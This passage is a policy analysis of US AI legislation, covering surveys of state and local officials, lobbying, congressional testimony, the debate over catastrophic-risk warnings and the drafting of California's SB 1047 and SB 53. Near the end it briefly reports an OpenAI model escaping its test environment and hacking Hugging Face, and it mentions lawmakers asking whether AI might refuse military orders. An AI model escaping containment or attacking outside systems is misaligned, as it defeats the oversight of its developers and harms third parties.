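The survey has serious limits. Legislators who answered are likely to be more interested in AI than the 98% who did not, and staff could answer for their legislator. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. Nobody from California or Texas took part, though California later passed a law on frontier AI. The survey also followed the email experiment, so some respondents may have recently read about AI in those emails.

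The sample included only roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a real gap of 15 percentage points between the parties could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The parties might therefore have disagreed even where Jacobson and colleagues found no significant difference. The large gaps on formal regulation and government expertise are harder to dismiss as chance.

In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. Among Democrats it rose from 75% to 84%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%, so the gap between the parties halved from 32 points to 16.

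The timing fits the idea that ChatGPT made officials more willing to regulate, though Hatz and colleagues can't rule out other causes. It also suggests that more attention to AI doesn't have to divide the parties, at least at first. These officials don't vote on state or federal AI laws, but city rules can influence state ones, as Seattle's guidelines did in Washington.

Among local officials, as among state legislators, the parties agreed more on AI's likely effects than on policy. Most local officials expected more surveillance (83%) and misinformation (69%). Most also supported stricter privacy rules (80%), rules to keep AI systems safe, robust and fair (72%) and, by a smaller majority, bias audits of hiring systems (52%). Democrats supported most of these policies more than Republicans did. Only 24% of officials supported a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether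 or not they work, and 58% opposed it. An official who expects AI to destroy jobs may therefore still reject a remedy proposed by a union or campaign group.

Over half of these officials (52%) felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt well enough informed. This is another reason to doubt that Hall and Deardorff's assumption of firm positions holds for AI.

### How AI bills came to divide the parties

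Jacobson and colleagues also studied how AI bills passed in three states, using committee and floor debates, testimony and voting records. They looked for four triggers of partisan division: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, which groups take part, and which policy field the bill belongs to. A bill about facial recognition, for example, could count as a policing bill, a schools bill or a privacy bill. They call the search for the field most favorable to a bill "subsystem shopping".

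| Law | What it required | How the parties voted |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the data behind software that helps decide whom to release before trial | Unanimous support |
| Illinois, 2019 | Notice and consent when employers use AI to review interview videos | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Reports on applicants' race when AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | A small bloc of Republicans opposed it |
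| Colorado, 2021 | Tests and reports on discrimination by insurers' AI systems | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition purchases by police and public schools, with interim rules | Some Republicans joined Democrats |

The Idaho bill first required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents, including the state's association of criminal defence lawyers, replied that biased algorithms were a theoretical problem, while the existing bail system already treated poorer defendants unfairly. During the committee hearing, the bill's Republican sponsor shifted his argument to transparency. The bill narrowly cleared the committee, he offered to amend it, and legislators removed the bias requirement. Supporters gave up the requirement in return for a disclosure law that both parties could accept, and it passed with no votes against it.

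Illinois's 2019 law only required employers to tell job applicants they were using AI and to get their consent, and the Chamber of Commerce registered support for it. Representative Flowers, a Democrat, worried that notice alone could give employers cover to use discriminatory systems. Two years later, legislators added a duty for employers to report on race. A Republican who supported the change called it only a small burden, but some of his colleagues thought it was too much for small businesses.

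Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted a light rule to hold off a stronger one, while Democrats accepted it as a first step. This is an ordinary compromise in bargaining, where two sides can support the same law for opposite reasons. Early agreement on AI bills is therefore poor evidence that the parties wanted similar rules.

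The two Colorado laws show that stricter rules don't always divide the parties more. The insurance law asked companies to test their own systems and report the results, with no enforcement, but every Republican opposed it. A year later, a temporary ban on buying facial recognition systems won some Republican votes, including from legislators who had spoken against the insurance bill. The second law applied to public bodies, not private companies, which probably made it easier for Republicans to support. It covered schools as well as police, so it was harder to treat as a fight about crime.

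Division between the parties narrows the bargaining range only if each party controls a veto player or one needs the other's votes. Democrats controlled the Colorado legislature, so the insurance bill could pass without Republican votes. In a state with one-party control, disagreements within that party could matter more.

### Did coordinated lobbying cause the division?

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the room for bipartisan action shrank as AI became tied to issues that already divide the parties, as lobbying became more coordinated, and as proposals became more demanding. The claim about lobbying resembles the accusation that AI coalitions make against each other, so it matters how well the evidence supports it.

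It is plausible that developers have become better organised, but the case studies can't show whether they have. The study lists witnesses but doesn't count lobbyists, track their spending or compare how closely groups worked together in 2019 and 2022. The case studies also end in 2022, so the evidence that division has grown since then comes from other sources, such as opinion polls and the Trump administration's statements on AI.

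In Colorado, organised lobbying and party division both fell between the first bill, on insurance, and the second, on facial recognition, a year later. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the insurance bill or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. Only two industry witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill, one from a trade association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company founded in 2017 with little lobbying experience. Six academics supported it.

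This is what Jacobson and colleagues would expect if organised lobbying divides the parties. But the two bills also differed in the industry involved, the type of rule and the importance of race in the debate, and any of these could explain the votes. The lobbying may also have been a result of the conflict rather than its cause, because a bill that threatens an industry and offends one party's principles will attract lobbyists as well as partisan opposition. In Illinois, too, the policy tool and the definition of the problem changed together, so the study can't show which one reduced Republican support.

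Idaho is the clearest evidence that lobbying does not always divide legislators. The American Bail Coalition, which represents bail insurers, helped draft and amend the bill. Its members would lose business if risk-assessment software led courts to release more people without bail. This experienced industry lobby pushed for AI regulation in a Republican state and helped produce a unanimous vote. Companies threatened by AI could make similar alliances elsewhere, though they might want rules that protect their own business more than the public.

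The study also covers only laws that passed, as Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge. If organised lobbying works mainly by killing bills, the study would leave out the strongest cases of narrowing. They argue that the same mechanisms should operate in failed bills, which is reasonable but unproven. The finding about lobbying is best treated as a hypothesis. The evidence that debates about race and regulation of private business can split the parties is somewhat stronger.

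### Who makes the claim

State legislators in the survey also ranked whom policymakers should listen to on AI. Republicans rated private companies a full standard deviation higher than Democrats did. Democrats gave more weight to academics, the federal government and international bodies. But both parties ranked academics about equally on questions about AI's ethical effects and its effects on security and competitiveness. A warning about AI might therefore reach more Republicans if it came from a professor or a company than if it came from a campaign group, though the survey didn't test any warnings.

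Experiments on other subjects show more directly how legislators respond to information about real bills. In 2015, the political scientist Adam Zelizer worked in a Southern state as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators concerned with veterans. As he describes in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills picked at random from 16. Each meeting involved short research reports and about 15 minutes of discussion. For every 20 legislators he briefed, roughly one more cosponsored a bill, a public sign of support.

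Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, reports this as a 60% increase over the usual rate of cosponsorship. As in the email experiment, the large relative increase amounted to fairly few additional legislators. Critical information about one bill reduced both cosponsorship and votes for it, so legislators seem to have responded to the content, not just the attention.

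When Zelizer repeated the experiment in 2016, he estimated that the effect on legislators who shared an office with someone he had briefed was about 60% as large as the direct effect. In *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, Zelizer (2019) concludes that legislators' positions depend on each other. Christian Fong, a political scientist interviewed by the Niskanen Center, found something similar in Congress. When a member joined a committee mid-session, colleagues who often cosponsored that member's bills voted with the member about four more times over the session.

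If AI works the same way, a coalition that persuades one respected specialist could influence many other legislators' votes without meeting them, especially where few members know much about AI. But Zelizer expects the effect to be much smaller on prominent, contested issues, where legislators already have more information. Veterans' bills are popular with both parties, which is no longer true of many AI bills.

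Lobbyists may not have the same success. Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023), in *The Limits of Lobbying*, ran four experiments with three lobbyists in two states. In one of them, a legislative staffer and an advocate for veterans gave different legislators the same information about the same bills. The staffer's briefings raised support by about 4 percentage points, while the advocate's had no detectable effect. The advocate was a disabled veteran with good connections in the legislature, so neither inexperience nor a lack of access seems to explain the difference. Camp and colleagues think legislators trusted the non-partisan staffer more.

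In the other three experiments, lobbyists for colleges and universities emailed legislators about funding programmes and asked them to tweet their support. This also had no measurable effect, and in the last experiment nobody tweeted. These results are limited evidence about lobbying in general, because a tweet is a narrow measure and the experiments tested only policy information, not campaign money or help with drafting a bill. An industry lobbyist who offers either might do better.

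Contact from voters may be more persuasive. *Call Your Legislator*, a field experiment in Michigan, found that a campaign urging people to contact randomly chosen legislators about a bill substantially affected those legislators' votes. This suggests that AI coalitions could achieve more by mobilising constituents than by sending another expert report. Mobilising constituents could also make it harder for a legislator to compromise if the callers demand a strict law, or no law, and refuse anything in between.

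Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, reports that information influences legislators most on bills they already lean towards for ideological reasons. A warning about catastrophic AI risk might therefore make sympathetic legislators more active without winning over many opponents, which could widen the distance between the two sides. But Zelizer also found that discussing bills in groups appeared to make support for them less partisan. If this held for AI, legislators might find more room to compromise in joint discussions than in separate meetings with each coalition.

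### What senators heard about AI

Witnesses at congressional hearings can influence how legislators understand AI before those legislators negotiate a bill. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analyses about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found that senators accepted three claims that industry witnesses often made: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies need to lead it to protect American values.

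Leach argues that these claims favour light regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation", or rules for particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted any new law to leave room for small companies and open-source models. Rijul Gupta, who runs Deep Media, warned against copying China's state-led approach. Rules like these could still require disclosure or limit certain uses, but they would leave little place for licensing or a pause.

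Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, said that he didn't expect a pause to happen and compared AI development to a gold rush. Two of the witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause. Leach reads Blumenthal's comment as a sign that belief in inevitable progress had ruled out stronger regulation. If so, it would be an example of what Schattschneider described, where a policy tool drops out of the debate before any vote. But Blumenthal may just have judged, correctly, that a pause didn't have the votes.

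Leach's evidence shows what people said better than it shows who influenced whom. She writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but her list has 21 witnesses. It puts eight of them under the technology industry only and another three under both industry and research. Two more had previously worked in the industry. The industry's share could therefore be from 38% to 62%, depending on who counts as industry. The larger figure includes researchers such as Bengio, who had called for a pause, so it exaggerates how many witnesses spoke for the companies' interests.

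The order of the statements is sometimes a problem too. Leach quotes a vice president of the chip company Nvidia saying that the AI genie is "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke in the first hearing, and the Nvidia executive didn't testify until the third. Senators may have picked up the idea from industry elsewhere, or they may have believed it already. To show that testimony changed their minds, a study would need evidence of what they thought beforehand.

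Scientists who worried about AI also made some of the largest claims about its benefits. Russell estimated that artificial general intelligence, AI that could match people across most tasks, would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. A senator could take this as a reason for strong safeguards or for building the technology quickly, so the same testimony can help coalitions that want opposite laws.

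### Fears of catastrophe among lawmakers

The survey of state legislators had no question about catastrophic risk. Its closest question was about autonomous weapons and the danger of an arms race, which is a different problem from losing control of AI. In the surveys of local officials, the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be bad or very bad rose from 35% in 2022 to 55% in 2023, but someone could give that answer because of lost jobs or misinformation. When asked whether AI would make a war between great powers more likely, 24% said they didn't know.

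Some members of Congress have since talked openly about catastrophe. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a House subcommittee roundtable in April 2026. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether the AI race could mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would agree on safeguards and feared that in ten years "the house is on fire". Several members also mentioned Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted access to because of its hacking abilities.

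The same members and others at the table also asked about fake pornographic images, sensitive government data, energy use and whether an AI system might refuse military orders. The roundtable shows that a Republican and a Democrat can both raise extreme risks in public, even while their parties disagree about how much to regulate. It can't show how common any of these fears are in Congress, and Min was himself one of the lawmakers voicing concern.

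Neither Crane's question nor Frost's warning committed them to a particular policy. Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, told the lawmakers he didn't think AI would kill them, but he still wanted serious government funding for AI safety research. A legislator who agreed with him and one who shared Crane's fear could both vote for that money. They would find it much harder to agree on licensing, because its value to them depends heavily on how dangerous they think the next model could be.

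## Do warnings of catastrophe help or hurt other demands?

Lawmakers at the House roundtable raised both human destruction and fake pornographic images. Campaigners more often treat such concerns as competing, and some who work on present harms think warnings of catastrophe take attention away from those harms. A similar question about policy demands is whether some groups' calls for a pause or a ban make moderate rules, such as disclosure, easier or harder to pass.

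### The charge of distraction

The charge that warnings of catastrophe distract from AI's present harms became prominent in 2023, when politicians in Washington, London and Brussels began to discuss existential risk, the risk that AI could end humanity or permanently disempower it. As *Big bang, low bar* recounts in a critique, the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Myers West of the AI Now Institute went further and called such narratives "a play to take all the air out of the room" and prevent meaningful action now, the journalist Lovely reports in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations*.

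AI companies' almost unanimous opposition to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, is hard to reconcile with the idea that they spread fear of catastrophe to avoid regulation. The bill addressed such catastrophes, specifically those that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, helped to write it. This doesn't fully clear the companies, because a company could issue vague warnings for free and still oppose a liability law that might be very expensive for it.

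Warnings could also crowd out demands about present harms without anyone intending it. Lovely, who is sympathetic to SB 1047, thinks the best case for this is that the bill used up political capital its supporters could have spent on something else. He replies that many of the bill's opponents praised other bills that addressed immediate harms. SB 1047 might even have helped those bills by giving its opponents a reason to support an alternative. But the opponents' praise alone doesn't show that those bills became more likely to pass.

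*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the claim that warnings of existential risk distract from present harms, and finds most of its premises weak. In one version of the claim, talk of existential risk creates hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and fast development then made more people worry. The paper does accept that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from present harms.

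*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) makes a charge of that kind against the technical work that companies describe as AI safety, though it says little about warnings of extinction. The paper compares this work to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel. It argues that when companies adopt limited rules of their own, governments have less reason to impose binding ones.

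Yew and Judge's main example is evaluations, which test what a model can do. Companies promise to add safeguards if a test finds a dangerous capability, and they describe the tests as scientific enough to support that promise. When legislators propose binding rules, the same companies say the science is too young. Anthropic, writing about SB 1047, called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had made a similar point to the federal government in 2023. Yew and Judge argue that the two claims reinforce each other, because immature tests need more research, and more research makes the voluntary system look more rigorous.

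Yew and Judge make related arguments about open-source exemptions and the use of AI to supervise other AI. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act, arguing that it was critical to innovation, and the final law exempts much of it, though not high-risk uses. Companies increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, and Yew and Judge worry that this hides the people who do the work and makes it harder to say who is liable when something goes wrong.

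The argument about evaluations is plausible, but a test can be good enough to trigger a company's own precautions and still be too unsettled to write into law. The evidence is also mostly about what companies requested, which can't show why legislators agreed. At least one member of Congress, the California Democrat Zoe Lofgren, did use the same reasoning. She called SB 1047 premature because AI safety science was "still in its infancy". She may have taken this view from the industry or reached it independently.

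If Yew and Judge are right, the problem is voluntary standards, and safety advocates who want mandatory audits are on their side. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, an advocate's post, describes a split between a camp that leans towards voluntary commitments and one that leans towards binding standards like those for medicines. Yew and Judge's criticism applies much more to the first camp.

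*AI Safety* (2024) blames the safety movement's influence for a change in the wording of the EU AI Act. In the April 2021 draft, "safety" mostly referred to people's health and rights or to the parts of a product that keep it safe. By December 2023, the paper argues, the wording had more to do with the safety of the AI, and the safety of people had arguably become secondary. This is weak evidence that the movement hurt other demands, since legislators can add rules for advanced models without removing protections for people. ChatGPT's release between the two dates could explain the new wording on its own.

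### Three experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract the public from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent between groups.

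Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be. The table shows the effect of reading about existential risk on these ratings, compared with reading nothing. If such warnings distracted people from present harms, the ratings of those harms would fall.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
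|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42* | +0.11* |

An asterisk marks a result that is not statistically significant after correction for testing multiple hypotheses, and a dash marks an estimate that Hoes and Gilardi don't report.

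The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction. The fall did not reappear in Study 3, which was larger and had participants rate every statement about each kind of risk, rather than one drawn at random as in Study 2. Judging from the reported p-value, Study 3 is compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is still possible, but one as large as Study 2 suggested is unlikely.

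Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Most people seem to stay concerned about bias or job loss after reading five alarming headlines.

Months of such headlines, or a longer argument, might have a different effect. Kestin and Soares (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) surveyed 89 people who attended a Harvard event of about an hour, at which Soares argued that advanced AI threatens human extinction. The attendees' average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with the largest increases among people who knew little about the subject. The survey had no questions about present harms, so it can't show whether the audience came to care less about them.

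### Why legislative time is different

People can worry more about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, because nothing limits their total concern. But a legislature has limited hearings, staff and days in session, so, as in Hall and Deardorff's model, time it spends on one bill is unavailable for others. If a committee has time for two AI bills and chooses one on frontier models, it can take up only one other. It may then drop a bill on biased hiring software, even if its members and their voters care about the issue as much as ever.

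Warnings could therefore distract legislators without any survey of the public showing it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against a simple account of distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to official agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

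Warnings of catastrophe could also increase the time legislators spend on AI. If the warnings persuade a committee to hold its first AI hearing, the committee may discuss other AI harms there too. The warnings are more likely to help other demands if the extra time comes from unrelated subjects, such as transport, than if it comes from other AI bills.

Some campaigners now combine the two kinds of risk in a single argument. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026 in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to messages about AI. The most effective story began with jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children. It then moved to the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups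 are too small to show how the wider public would respond.

Learning about present harms can also increase support for the most drastic remedies. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) reports an experiment in which some participants learned about deceptive uses of AI in elections. Of these participants, 38% supported a complete stop to AI development and use, compared with 29% of the control group. A follow-up study also found an increase. People can therefore want a ban without fearing extinction, and a campaign about deepfakes might produce more support for one than its organisers intended.

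### Does a demand for a pause help moderate rules?

Researchers call the more extreme groups in a movement its radical flank, and they have two opposing theories about how it affects moderates. Moderates may look more reasonable by contrast, or the public may associate them with the extreme groups and think worse of the whole movement.

In the bargaining example, either effect would change which laws the governor would accept. The governor wanted a law at 3 and, when signing anything above 2 meant losing 2 points, would accept laws only up to 4. If calls for a pause made a law at 4 look mild to voters, the governor might lose only 1 point by signing it, and would then accept laws up to 5. If opponents persuaded voters that any AI law was a step towards a pause, the governor might lose 2.5 points, and would then accept laws only up to 3.5.

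*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the two theories in online experiments on animal rights (1,116 people) and climate change (1,656 people). Radical groups tend to be radical in both demands and tactics, and earlier research had not tried to separate their effects, so Simpson and colleagues varied the two independently. In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group that wanted to phase out fossil fuels either over 15 years or within one. The group either held peaceful marches or damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

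Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderate group from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale, and from 5.01 to 5.25 on a 7-point scale in the animal rights experiment. Both effects are small, about 0.14 standard deviations. The moderate group seemed less extreme by comparison, and participants identified with it more. Republicans and Democrats responded alike.

Radical demands had almost no such effect. In the climate experiment, they changed support for the moderate group by about half a point out of 100, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the animal rights experiment, they made participants identify more with the moderate group but not support it more. Radical demands also reduced support for the group that made them, from 4.46 to 2.53 in the animal rights experiment.

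A public letter calling for a pause on AI combines a radical demand with a peaceful tactic, a combination that did little to help moderates in these experiments. This research therefore doesn't support the argument that calls for a ban create room for disclosure rules.

The experiments have other limits. Every participant read about two groups, so the experiments can't show whether moderates would do better or worse if the more extreme group didn't exist. Participants also read about one group soon after the other, which Simpson and colleagues say may favour contrast over association. A bill needs support for the policy itself, but the experiments reported extra support only for an organisation, not for its cause. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics left views on broader issues unchanged, and the climate experiment found no sign that they reduced support for climate policies.

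Opponents also influence how the public sees a movement. In American AI politics they try to link the two groups, which nobody did in the experiments. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that David Sacks described a "doomer industrial complex" with a strategy of "regulatory capture", meaning companies were using fear to get rules that suited them. Trump officials also pressed Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop bills on safety and transparency. This is consistent with discrediting by association, but the officials might have opposed those bills even if nobody had proposed a pause.

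The nearest test on AI is a poll, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. They preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%, and a temporary ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. Mandatory standards are therefore a natural compromise for these voters. But the AI Policy Institute favours regulation, and the comparison doesn't show that hearing about a ban makes standards more popular. To test that, researchers would have to ask some voters about standards alone and others about standards after describing a campaign for a ban.

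A proposed pause could also help moderate rules pass by changing what legislators expect to happen if they do nothing. In the bargaining example, the governor accepted stricter laws because the ballot measure would otherwise have imposed one at 8. The threat has to be believable, however. If nobody expects a ban to pass, a petition for one doesn't change what legislators expect to happen without a deal, no matter how many people sign it.

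### When companies ask for a way to slow down

Calls to slow AI used to come mostly from outside AI companies' leadership. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes two public letters from 2023, one asking for a pause and one comparing AI's dangers to pandemics and nuclear war. Some critics pointed out that several of the main signatories ran AI companies and could have paused on their own. One of them, Bryson, called the second letter "openly regulatory interference". In 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which had more than 50,000 signatories by the Center for AI Safety's count.

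In July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that 1,134 people had signed the letter at launch, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its co-founders. The number later reached 1,324, according to the blogger Willison, who lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. Amodei returned to the subject in an essay in September.

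The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development, which is much less than a pause. Fortune (2026) calls its language careful and slightly vague. The blogger thezvi strongly supports the request and, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reads it as preparation for future coordination rather than a call to slow down now. Both people who think a pause today would be a mistake and people who want one as soon as possible could sign it.

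Companies have a reason to want such tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a situation in which each company might prefer that all of them slow down but would lose out by doing so alone. A rule would solve this problem only if it applied to every company. A company can therefore sincerely want an international agreement and still fight a state law. It could also support a distant agreement because it expects the talks to delay binding rules at home, and readers can't tell from the letter alone which motive a company has.

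Support from chief executives makes it harder to call slowing AI a radical idea. A flank is radical only in comparison with the rest of its movement, and on this question some company heads are now closer to the safety movement than many legislators are. The government has also begun to hold models back. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials reviewed its capabilities. Compared with these measures, a law that only requires disclosure or incident reporting should look modest. People who want to prohibit superintelligence are still a radical flank, though perhaps a less isolated one.

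Company support could also drive away other allies, even if the idea no longer seems radical. Sacks, who spoke of regulatory capture, and Bryson, who criticized the 2023 letter, held very different political positions, but both treated the industry's involvement as a reason for suspicion. Unions and civil rights groups that distrust AI companies might react the same way.

None of this shows yet that the calls of 2026 have made any law easier to pass. The letter came out within weeks of the attack on Hugging Face, so legislators who turned to AI safety that summer could have been responding to either. The participants in Hoes and Gilardi's study and in Simpson and colleagues' were members of the public, who don't have to find time for a bill or face lobbyists as legislators do. The signatories haven't had to give anything up, because the letter leaves open who would decide when to slow down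 and which companies would have to obey. Their response to a bill that let officials delay the signatories' own next model would be better evidence of a law's prospects than the number of signatures.

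## What did each side give up in the state laws?

Between September 2025 and July 2026, the governors of California, New York and Illinois signed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier AI. A stricter California bill, SB 1047, had failed in 2024. Successive drafts of the bills show which policy tools disappeared and when, but they seldom show who insisted on a change.

### The bill California's governor vetoed

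State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 for models more powerful than any that existed at the time. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes what the bill required in June 2024, after the state Senate had passed it 32 to 1.

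Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a very destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. It also had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, get a certificate of compliance from an outside auditor.

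A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would accredit the auditors and oversee the developers. The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30% for later ones. The bill also made cloud companies check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train such a model, and it planned a public computing cluster called CalCompute.

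SB 1047 combined incident reporting, audits and liability with duties to tell the state about safety plans. The committee stressed that the bill did not create a licensing system, and it was right, because no official had to approve a model. But the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models went further than liability usually does. A developer had to judge whether its own model was too risky to release and could be sued for judging badly.

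Legislators both weakened and strengthened the bill as it moved along. Amendments that the committee proposed in June added the audit requirement and let the new division update the computing threshold starting in 2027.

The larger concessions came in August. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, lists them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Wiener gave up the Frontier Model Division and moved its main duties to an existing agency. He also agreed that the attorney general could seek civil penalties only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Under the earlier text, a company with a careless safety plan could have paid a penalty before anything went wrong. Anthropic had asked for both changes.

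Other amendments answered narrower complaints. Developers no longer had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. They had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model had no duties under the bill, which mattered to open-source developers. Wiener also dropped a rule on uniform prices that both startups and larger companies had objected to.

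In the August amendments, supporters gave up a new agency and early enforcement but gained more public disclosure and firmer audits. The amendments required developers to publish their safety plans and audit reports, with some redactions, instead of sending them only to the state as in the earlier draft. They also made the rules for auditors binding and allowed penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented a company's compliance.

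Most opponents did not change their minds. The San Francisco Public Press counts 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition to SB 1047, though it is unclear from that count how many still objected to the amended text. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* lists Andreessen Horowitz, the startup investor Y Combinator and the trade group Chamber of Progress among the loudest critics. They argued that liability would hurt small companies and, misleadingly, that developers could go to jail if someone misused their products. Removing the perjury penalty and exempting small adaptations should have eased those two worries, so the critics probably still objected to liability itself.

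Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, reproduced in the *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (September 5, 2025)*, he objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe, and he rejected the argument that only the federal government should act.

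### What California dropped to get SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed an expert group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley. Li had opposed SB 1047. The group's report, published in June 2025, favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation. According to Transformer, these recommendations mostly matched the policies Newsom had vetoed, except that the report did not seriously discuss legal liability.

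Wiener used the report to shape a second bill, SB 53. By July 2025, it required large developers to publish safety plans and follow them, to report serious incidents and, from 2030, to submit to independent audits. It did not make them pay for catastrophic harm caused by their models. It also dropped the first bill's release ban, shutdown requirement and checks on cloud customers.

Legislators then narrowed the bill again in late August and early September. According to the Assembly committee, they did so "to address opposition concerns". The main changes were:

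- They removed the audits.
- They cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue at which a company counts as a large developer from $100 million to $500 million.
- They took away the attorney general's power to adjust which companies the law covers, and had a state department advise the legislature instead.
- They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who reports a danger has no protection under the law.
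- They barred cities and counties from passing their own rules on frontier models.

Some smaller edits could matter just as much. The July draft required a developer to report any theft of its model weights that could lead to safety risks, but the final text requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the Public Press that a thief with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. A report made only after someone is hurt may come too late to help.

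Companies also no longer had to publish their assessments of models used only internally. Instead, they send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. This is closer to a compromise than a defeat for either side, because officials learn about unreleased models while competitors and the public do not.

One late change made the bill stricter by lowering the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, had asked Wiener at a hearing why he chose 100.

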